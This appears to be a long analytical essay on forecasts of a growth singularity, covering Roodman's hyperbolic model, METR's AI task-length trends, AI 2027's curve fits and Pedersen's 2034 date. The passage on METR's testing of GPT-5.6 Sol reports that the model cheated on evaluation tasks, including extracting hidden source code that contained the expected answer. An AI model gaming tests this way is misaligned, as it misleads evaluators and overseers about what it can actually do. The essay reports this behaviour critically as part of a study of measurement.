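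Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data. Researchers can estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon dates at old sites, assuming that more people leave more remains. These records often show a burst of growth in one region, which the archaeologists link to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel thinks such data are weak evidence against a hyperbola, but he gives about a one in three chance that they can't help at all in choosing between one accelerating curve and several periods.

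### A test that moved the date by four years

Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures could change his result. He reduced every estimate by an amount that depended on its uncertainty. This divided the output of 10,000 BCE by about 2.7, that of the year 1 by 2.1 and that of 1700 by 1.3, and barely changed recent values. The median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he instead raised the old figures by the same factors, it moved to 2043.

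This is good evidence that the date doesn't depend much on the overall level of the ancient estimates. But the test shifts all the estimates in the same direction, by factors that shrink smoothly over time. In both versions, output grows faster between the years 1 and 1700 than in the ten thousand years before. An error in one important value could remove that acceleration.

An error in the estimate for the year 1 could explain why growth appears to speed up. In Roodman's table, world population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so average growth was 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.064% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 237 million, growth was about 0.041% a year in both periods. Roodman's estimate would then be 29% too low, which is within the uncertainty range of 75% either way that he uses for that date. For output growth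 to be the same in both periods, the true value in the year 1 would have to be about 80% higher than his estimate, which is just outside the range.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends continuous acceleration, but he accepts this problem. In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, he makes a strong argument for his view. Output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous ten thousand years, and nobody thinks it grew nearly that much. But he concedes that the inference could fail if the estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

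Correcting such an error would not necessarily remove Roodman's pole. Growth after 1700 would still be much faster than before, and a hyperbola fitted to the whole record would still have a positive exponent. But almost all the evidence for the pole would come from a single acceleration, between about 1700 and the mid-twentieth century. Roodman's test can't show whether that acceleration was part of a long trend or happened only once, because it always fits a hyperbola.

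### Is the exponent above zero?

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, which leaves out the Industrial Revolution. His range for the feedback exponent, about −0.2 to 0.5, excludes Kremer's value of about 1 but includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether the exponent equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55, which still implies infinite output at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed that the test against 0 was more important and that his essay had mixed up the two tests.

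Roodman is right about the mathematics, but the early data don't settle the question even by his standard. Garfinkel's range includes both positive and negative values, so the population figures before 1700 are compatible with both views. Garfinkel puts little weight on the regression because the figures are so poor.

Christiano also dislikes the method, because he thinks acceleration should be measured over doublings of the economy instead of calendar years. The economy doubled very few times in ancient times, so on his view several thousand years without acceleration are weak evidence against a trend. By the same reasoning, the recent past should count heavily, because output has doubled almost four times since 1950. Its growth rate has fallen over that period. Christiano acknowledges that decades of stagnation should make us think continued stagnation is more likely.

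### One industrial transition

Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change from a slow-growing kind of economy to a fast-growing one. In an addendum to his essay, he gives several reasons, the first being that most prominent economic historians seem to agree.

The revolution was also very local. Britain produced far more than its share of the main inventions, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, is thought to have made very little technical progress in the same period. If the number of people were the main source of ideas, we would expect China to have been ahead. In modern times, too, institutions can hold back growth whatever the population size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history.

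Energy could explain why growth was slow everywhere before then. People in farming societies got nearly all their power from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store that power or send it far. Coal and later electricity removed this limit. After such a change, an economy can grow faster for a long time without its growth rate continuing to rise.

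Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial societies, including science, education, law and transport. Christiano doesn't find this list a convincing reason to prefer sudden jumps, and asks why all these things should have changed at once. If they changed at different times, their combined effect would look gradual. He also argues that a model with several separate periods has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

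Both objections have some force, but an industrial transition could easily take two or three centuries as one change encouraged the next. In Robert Allen's account, which Garfinkel summarises, growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. This process would produce a few centuries of rising growth and then a fairly steady rate, roughly matching the modern figures. A hyperbola explains the rise equally well but is a poor fit for the steadier growth that followed.

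The evidence from before 1700 doesn't settle which view is right, and Garfinkel says his own preference is not firm. The evidence since 1950 favours a transition, at least for now. Christiano doesn't trust the singularity dates from Roodman's hyperbolic model either, and he says that Roodman agrees. But he concludes from the long record that rapid acceleration in the future is a real possibility.

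### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson uses a history of separate periods to make a forecast. He describes two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own growth rate and starting size. A fast-growing curve can be too small to notice for a long time before it overtakes the others and determines the overall growth rate. Roodman matches the resulting waves of growth to the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions.

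Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, quotes Hanson's prediction in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Hanson thought that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, a new mode could well arrive within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. Even if each doubling took two years, a mode lasting twenty doublings would be over in forty years.

The forecast is based on very few transitions. If the periods are foraging, farming and industry, there have been two, and little is known about the foraging economy that preceded the first. The predicted timing also depends on when each period is taken to begin.

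A simpler calculation with Roodman's output figures shows how sensitive the projected date is. The calculation assumes that farming began in 10,000 BCE and that industry will multiply output by the same factor as farming did before the next growth mode begins. It also assumes that output will grow at its 2010–2019 average rate until then, and that the next speed-up will be as large as the last.

| Start of the industrial period | Doubling time in farming | Doubling time in industry | Next mode begins | Its doubling time |
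|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1,471 years | 42 years | 2027 | 15 months |
| 1820 | 1,335 years | 30 years | 2063 | 8 months |
| 1870 | 1,255 years | 25 years | 2087 | 6 months |

A historian could defend any of the three starting dates, yet the predictions they give for the next transition span sixty years. Using foraging as the guide gives a worse estimate. Output grew about 32-fold between 1 million BCE and 10,000 BCE. If the industrial mode began in 1820 and ended after the same amount of growth, the next mode should have started in 1986, a date that has already passed.

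Hanson fitted smooth curves to different data, so his doubling time is shorter than any in the table. His method has the same weakness, because two transitions are too few to show how much the next one will vary. Roodman also criticises the theory behind the method, because a sum of exponentials implies that the beginnings of industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and took a long time to become visible.

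Growth in separate periods could still lead to a singularity. If each period's growth were much faster than the last and ended after a similar number of doublings, the periods would get shorter and converge on a finite date, as Panov's phases did. Garfinkel, who prefers this kind of history to a hyperbola, thinks a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that growth will jump at least once more is above 50%. But that estimate leaves the year of the jump almost completely open.

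### A broken link and a possible repair

Kremer's loop suggests a reason for the slowdown since about 1960. Once birth rates fell, a bigger economy no longer made the population grow ever faster. The number of people who could come up with new ideas therefore stopped accelerating, and so did economic growth.

On this account AI could restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers. A company could use its profits to buy computers that run AI researchers, whereas it can't use them to raise the birth rate. More output would pay for more researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. The software wouldn't need to be cleverer than people for this to work, as long as it could do research and people could make more copies of it as the economy grew.

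Growth theory supports this idea. According to Karnofsky, most mainstream models imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. He thinks automating research alone would probably be enough. A shortage of something else, such as energy or time for experiments, could still hold growth back.

The broken loop only partly fits the history. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth was still speeding up for most of that time, so a loop from people to ideas should have made incomes in the leading economies grow faster and faster well before 1960. Ideas may already have been getting harder to find, or much of the later acceleration in world output may have come from poorer countries catching up.

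Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't support the 2047 date. Under the old loop, each new researcher took about twenty years to raise and educate. An AI version could run much faster, so its feedback exponent and growth rate could be very different. It would also begin only when AI was good enough at research, and ancient population figures can't be used to predict when that will be. If AI did make output explode in 2047, a curve fitted to the years since 10,000 BCE would have given the right date by luck.

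An accelerating economy could also end in collapse rather than explosion. In one of Roodman's simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources. Growth still accelerates, but then resources collapse and output falls to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short. He takes the infinity in his main model as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and thinks it could rise or fall sharply.

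Karnofsky's best guess is that the old figures fit a long hyperbolic trend reasonably well, though he is far from confident. If better data showed no such trend, he could no longer rely on Roodman's extrapolation, but he thinks Hanson's could replace it and would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. He would also keep the argument from growth theory and the observation that growth rates have changed dramatically before, which makes steady growth a poor default assumption.

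The last two points hold up well. The Industrial Revolution happened whatever the population was in the year 1, and a feedback loop through AI can work whether or not Kremer was right about ancient farmers. Hanson's extrapolation is a much weaker replacement because its timing depends on two transitions whose dates are partly a matter of choice. Without the long-run trend, Karnofsky still has good reasons to take explosive growth seriously, but he has to estimate its date from progress in AI.

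## AI task length: how the fitted period and curve change the date

Forecasters who base a date on AI progress itself often start from the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to its January 2026 figures, the time horizon will reach one working month in July 2028 if the trend since 2019 continues, or in February 2027 if the trend since 2024 continues.

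METR fits an exponential, so neither date is a pole. Other forecasters have fitted the same measurements with curves that have a pole, and their poles range from November 2025 to about 2030.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful times for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

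An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the scores, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. This logistic curve runs across task lengths rather than calendar years, so it doesn't imply that AI progress will level off.

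Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon h of 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% time horizon was only about 70 minutes. The fitted success curve falls so slowly with task length that the model should still complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

A time horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

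METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes these values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
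| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's newest published estimate of AI task length, from June 2026, is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the model's cheating.

### Three periods, three dates

The next table starts from Opus 4.5's task length of 320 minutes in late November 2025 and uses each of METR's three doubling times to calculate when task length would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month. Reaching 167 hours takes almost exactly five doublings. The last column repeats the calculation from both ends of Opus 4.5's 95% range.

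| Trend since | Doubling time | One working month | Using the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | December 2027 to January 2029 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | April 2027 to January 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | October 2026 to April 2027 |

Changing the fitted period moves the date by 17 months. For tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, the gap grows to two and a half years, from December 2027 to the middle of 2030. Each of these dates depends on a threshold that the forecaster picks, so none of them is a point at which the curve becomes infinite.

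Growth may really have changed in 2024, because AI companies had begun to scale up training on tasks that take many steps. But this may have been a one-time gain. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can't multiply a large part of its budget as quickly as a small one.

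The recent trend also rests on few measurements. METR measured only 14 models on its new tasks, 11 of which were the best available when they came out. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Measurements this noisy can establish a trend over several years, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it changed in the last two.

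The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With the old tasks, the trend would reach tasks one working month long in March 2028 instead of September 2027.

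A forecaster who uses the long-run doubling time still has to choose a starting point. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) extends the long-run trend to a working month in 2030, not 2028. A curve that doubles every 196.5 days and reaches 167 hours at the start of 2030 would have been at about 50 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out, but the model's measured time horizon was more than six times that. Starting from the latest model makes sense if progress has sped up, but then the old doubling time is probably out of date too.

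The next measurement seemed to favour the faster trend. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to early February 2026 gives about 7 hours on the slowest of the three trends and a little over 9 on the fastest. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member recalls that the 2019–2025 trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The staff member already felt that their month-old forecasts were much too conservative.

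But when METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slow trend. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0% to 50% and Opus 4.6 had one of 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Still, a handful of tasks can decide which trend a new model appears to follow, so one good result is weak evidence for the fastest trend.

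### A hyperbola with five poles

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential curve because it fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected logistic growth, because it had seen no slowdown and small differences in the data would give very different ceilings.

In August 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong tried a hyperbola anyway:

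H = C / (T − t)^q

H is the time horizon, T is the pole, and q is 1 divided by the feedback exponent b. The contributor fitted the curve with several values of q.

| q | Pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

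Each step up in q moves the pole about six months later, the same trade-off between date and exponent as in the population fits. The fit kept improving until q reached 40. That should have been a warning, because a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential, and its pole is far away. If the spacing in the table continued, q = 40 would put the pole in about 2046.

The contributor preferred values of q up to 3 because comparable exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and because they assumed that an AI able to do month-long tasks would be at most a few months from doing tasks of any length. Neither reason came from the measurements. With q = 3, the largest value allowed, the pole fell two days after von Foerster's.

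By early October 2026 the first two dates had passed. Opus 4.5 came out 18 days after the first, with a time horizon of about five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol followed seven weeks after the second, with a time horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's standard scoring.

The post's main evidence was that the hyperbola had a much smaller error than the exponential. Another contributor read the code and found that it fitted the two curves differently. The code minimised squared errors in the time horizons themselves for the hyperbola, but in their logarithms for the exponential. It then compared the two curves by their errors in the time horizons.

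If a curve gives 2 minutes for a model whose time horizon is 1 minute, and 200 minutes for a model whose time horizon is 100, both values are too high by a factor of two, so the errors are equal in logarithms. In minutes, the second error is 100 times as large as the first, and its square is 10,000 times as large. A fit in logarithms therefore gives weak and strong models equal weight, but a fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the strongest few, so the comparison in minutes was biased towards the hyperbola.

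With q = 2, the hyperbola's total error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. When the second contributor fitted the exponential the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential's error dropped to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also fit much worse than the exponential when both fits used logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction.

This removed the evidence for those poles, but it didn't establish that growth will stay exponential. The second contributor also tried a double exponential and an S-shaped curve. Both matched the past about as well by eye, but the double exponential gave much faster future growth and the S-shaped curve gave much slower growth.

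A more thorough reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used results up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. An exponential, two faster curves and one that levels off all fitted the data about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a task length of one working month. A METR researcher replied that results from older models, back to 2019, would probably count against some of these curves, but the four still scored about the same after the author added those models.

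### The shrinking doublings in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, brought a curve with a pole to a much larger audience. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025 with a model that forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

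One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level the forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40–45% to a curve they called superexponential. This curve started at 15 minutes in 2025, its first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Like Panov's phases, these intervals add up to a finite total, in this case 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

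In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal objected, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, that the forecasters had barely justified this curve and had put no uncertainty on the 10%. The table shows how much that number changes the time it takes to get from a 15-minute time horizon to three levels. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| Each doubling shorter by | One working month | Ten working years | Pole |
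|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 months | 73 months | none |
| 5% | 34 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 23 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The two main forecasters disagreed about how long a task a superhuman coder would need to handle, with Nikola Jurkovic choosing six weeks and Eli Lifland choosing ten years. If the doubling time stayed constant, that difference would shift the forecast date a great deal. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching ten working years takes only about nine months longer than reaching one working month.

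The starting point hardly matters either, because the 45-month total doesn't include it. A Reddit user lowered the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. A forecast of when AI will be able to do long tasks should depend on the length of the tasks it can do now.

titotal also fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They were nearly indistinguishable over the past, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached a few months. With only 11 data points, titotal thought, METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

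The model also assumed that better AI would speed up AI research, which added a second source of acceleration to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms only 3–30% faster.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters blamed the model's poor results when run backward largely on a bug. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With all corrections, including those prompted by another critic, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters accepted that many curves fit the past, but argued that an imperfect model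 combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that reaching one with a finite amount of computing requires faster-than-exponential growth at some point. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these for a 1,000-year task should need little more for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require new specialist knowledge.

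The original write-up had already noted a problem with the first argument, which is that METR measures the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it beats a person. Even a superhuman AI could have a finite time horizon if its success keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people. titotal doubts that the second argument applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

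The second argument makes some acceleration plausible, but neither argument determines when it should start or how quickly the doubling time should shrink. With the original settings, the time horizon would go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and no measurement of today's models can test that. The forecasters also now define the acceleration relative to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Converting a pole on that scale to a calendar date requires a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow.

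The group's later model, the AI Futures Model, has a setting for how much easier or harder successive doublings become. In its note on limitations, METR says this setting alone can move the date of the first "automated coder" between 2028 and 2050. Under the model's definition, a company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

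In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved slightly earlier again. They had also added other forecasting methods, so they relied less on METR's time horizon. This was sensible, because by then METR could barely measure the strongest models.

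### Running out of long tasks

The current suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest. None is longer than 30 hours, so a forecast of a 167-hour time horizon concerns tasks more than five times as long as any that METR has given a model. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the suite as "now nearly saturated". In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

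Few long tasks are available to constrain the fitted curve, so its shape has a large influence on the result. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, an extra term that had penalised steep curves and made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's time horizon came out too long. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

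Failures on trivial tasks can have the same flattening effect. As an experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many overestimates. A rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

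All this has a fairly small effect on the date if the doubling time stays the same. Lowering the latest time horizon by 20% would delay every threshold by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months. Halving it would delay them by three to six and a half months.

How METR counts cheating makes a much bigger difference. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated results with them excluded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns below extend each result from the date of METR's report, 26 June 2026.

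| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | One working month, doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5–40) | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| Left out | 71 hours (13–11,400) | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | already reached | already reached |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes four and a half doublings, or between 13 months and two and a half years of progress. Counting cheating as failure is the most reasonable choice for a forecast of useful work, because an employer gains nothing from a program that has only found the answer key. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

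The result also can't show which trend is right, because both trends give values inside the range of 5 to 40 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slow trend gives 11.4 hours for late June 2026, almost exactly the standard estimate, and the fast trend gives 28 hours.

### METR's case for the trend

In METR's January note on limitations, one of the original work's main authors makes the case for the trend. Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so large errors in individual values barely change the slope. For example, it matters little whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. METR describes the long-run slope and the date it implies as more important than the exact figure for any one model.

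This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it is less helpful for the recent one, which covers only about eight doublings, compared with about thirteen since 2019. An error that affects only the longest tasks would distort the recent slope more. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has raised this possibility because people have mostly not timed the longest tasks. If METR's estimates for them are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

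A forecaster also has to decide what a time horizon of one working month would mean, because time horizons vary by type of task. Those in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Even if computer-use horizons grew at the same rate as software horizons, they would reach any given level about 16 to 19 months later on the fast trend and around three years later on the slow one. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

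Office work also differs from the tasks in the suite, which come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. Some jobs are worth handing to a machine only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length.

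Projects that last for months usually involve other people, but every task in METR's suite is for one worker alone, with no back-and-forth between the AI and a person. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job independently, or only with the feedback that a manager would give a human employee. It can't yet answer this from its time-horizon measurements.

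## Five AI indicators and a date in July 2034

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen calculated that the singularity would occur on Tuesday 18 July 2034, and put a countdown with millisecond precision on his website. His essay, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, uses five indicators of AI progress, none of which is METR's time horizon. The date comes entirely from one of them, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that researchers notice in a system without having designed them.

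### One vote out of five

| Series | What it measures | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores on a multiple-choice exam for language models | No pole |
| Tokens per dollar | How much AI text a dollar buys, as a logarithm | No pole |
| Release intervals | Time between leading models, inverted so that shorter is better | No pole |
| "Emergent" papers | Papers on the archive arXiv in the previous 12 months | Pole in July 2034 |
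| Copilot code share | Share of code written by AI | Fits any pole |

Pedersen rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a hyperbola:

y = k / (T − t) + c

T is the pole. For any candidate T, least squares gives the best k and c for each series. He found that the total error across all five series was always smallest at the latest date he allowed the computer to search, so the series together gave no date. This happened because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line, and a straight line fits noisy data well enough.

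He then changed the rule and calculated R² for each series separately at every candidate date. A series counted toward the final date only if its R² rose to a peak and then fell, which excluded any series whose R² kept improving as the candidate date moved further away. Only the paper count had a peak. Copilot's series has just two points, so a curve with two adjustable constants passes through both whatever the candidate date.

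Pedersen acknowledges that the date depends heavily on the paper count. Leaving that series out moves the date to the end of the search range, but the date doesn't change if he leaves out any other series. After a reader, Connor Shepherd, pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them by between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points and still got the same date to the millisecond.

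He also calculated a 95% interval by moving the pole earlier and later until the fit became clearly worse. Like von Foerster's margin, this interval assumes that the hyperbola is the right curve. Even if it is, the interval may be too narrow. Each count covers twelve months, so if he recorded the counts monthly, neighbouring points would share eleven months of papers and provide much less information than the same number of non-overlapping counts.

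### Any upward bend produces a pole

Pedersen takes a peak in R² as a sign that a series curves towards a pole. But his rule compares the hyperbola only with a straight line, so a series with any upward bend will usually pass.

Three yearly values are enough to see why. If the second rise is r times the first, and r is greater than 1, a hyperbola of this type fits all three values exactly, with its pole 2/(r − 1) years after the last value.

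| Three yearly values | Second rise ÷ first rise | Pole after the last value |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 1.0 | none |
| 100, 200, 310 | 1.1 | 20 years |
| 100, 200, 350 | 1.5 | 4 years |
| 100, 200, 400 | 2.0 | 2 years |

The last row is a quantity that doubles every year. This is exponential growth, which has no pole, yet the hyperbola fits it with an R² of 1 and puts a pole two years away. A year later the last three values would be 200, 400 and 800, and the fitted pole would again be two years away, as it would be every year after that.

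The paper count may well be growing in this way. On a hyperbola with its pole in July 2034, the yearly rise in early 2026 is about 24% larger than the rise the year before. The same is true of an exponential growing by 24% a year. The two curves differ in earlier years, since the hyperbola's rises would have been growing by only about 15% a year five years before, but a few years of paper counts would need very little noise to reveal that. Pedersen dismisses exponentials for another reason. He chose the hyperbola because it gives a date: "We need a function that hits infinity at a finite time."

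Data from before 2034 can show which curve is better. If the hyperbola is right, the yearly rise should be 40% larger than the previous year's by July 2029 and twice as large by July 2032, whereas on the exponential it would still be 24% larger.

### How often chance supplies a date

If a series' true trend is a straight line, random errors are as likely to bend it up as down, so about half of all such series would show a peak if the search extended far enough into the future. Leaving out Copilot, Pedersen had four series that could show a peak. If all four had been straight lines with independent errors, the chance of at least one peak would have been 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%.

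A stricter rule would accept a pole only when it fits better than a line by a margin that chance would rarely produce. The table shows how often at least one series would still pass if none had a real pole and their errors were independent.

| Chance that one series passes | 5 series tried | 20 series tried |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |

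The usual correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of series. An analyst who tries five series and wants at most a 5% chance of a false pole should test each at the 1% level. Pedersen's rule has no such threshold, because a peak of any height counts.

Even this correction doesn't account for all of Pedersen's choices. Statisticians use "forking paths" to mean the many points at which an analyst could reasonably have chosen differently, and *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) cites work by Gelman and Loken on how they affect significance tests. Pedersen could have searched for a word other than "emergent", counted papers by month, or left tokens per dollar unlogged. Five series with two possible transformations and three possible starting years make thirty fits. If the fits were independent, a 5% test would find at least one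 false pole 79% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A better protection is for the forecaster to publish, before looking at the data, the list of series, how each will be measured, which curves will be compared and what result would count as a pole. Any resulting date could then be checked against data that didn't exist when the rule was written. Choosing milestones in advance is hard because the compiler already knows the history, but nobody knows next year's paper count yet.

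Chance is probably not the main problem with the paper count, since interest in the subject has surely grown. But the choice of candidate indicators still matters a great deal. For example, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If the 2026 rate held all year, the three-value formula would put the pole in early April 2027, more than seven years before Pedersen's.

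Todd has a simpler explanation for much of this acceleration. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. The sum of two such exponentials never reaches infinity at a finite date, but its growth rate rises over time, unlike that of a single exponential, so it would easily be counted towards the singularity date.

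Pedersen suggests adding more series, including three more AI benchmarks, purchases of computing power and salaries. That would help only if their poles agreed. Under a rule that keeps whichever series has a peak, adding candidates just makes it more likely that the method will produce a date.

### Are people accelerating while machines are not?

Pedersen reads the pole as the point by which the present trend must either level off or turn into something different, much as Johansen and Sornette read theirs. He doesn't expect the number of papers to become infinite in 2034. He also concludes from the failure of the other four series that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates.

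The second half of that claim is partly right. A count of papers measures what researchers choose to write about, and it could keep climbing even if the models stopped improving. But it also rises when there are more researchers. If the total number of AI papers doubled and the share about emergence stayed the same, the count would double without anyone becoming more excited. Dividing by the total number of AI papers would remove this effect.

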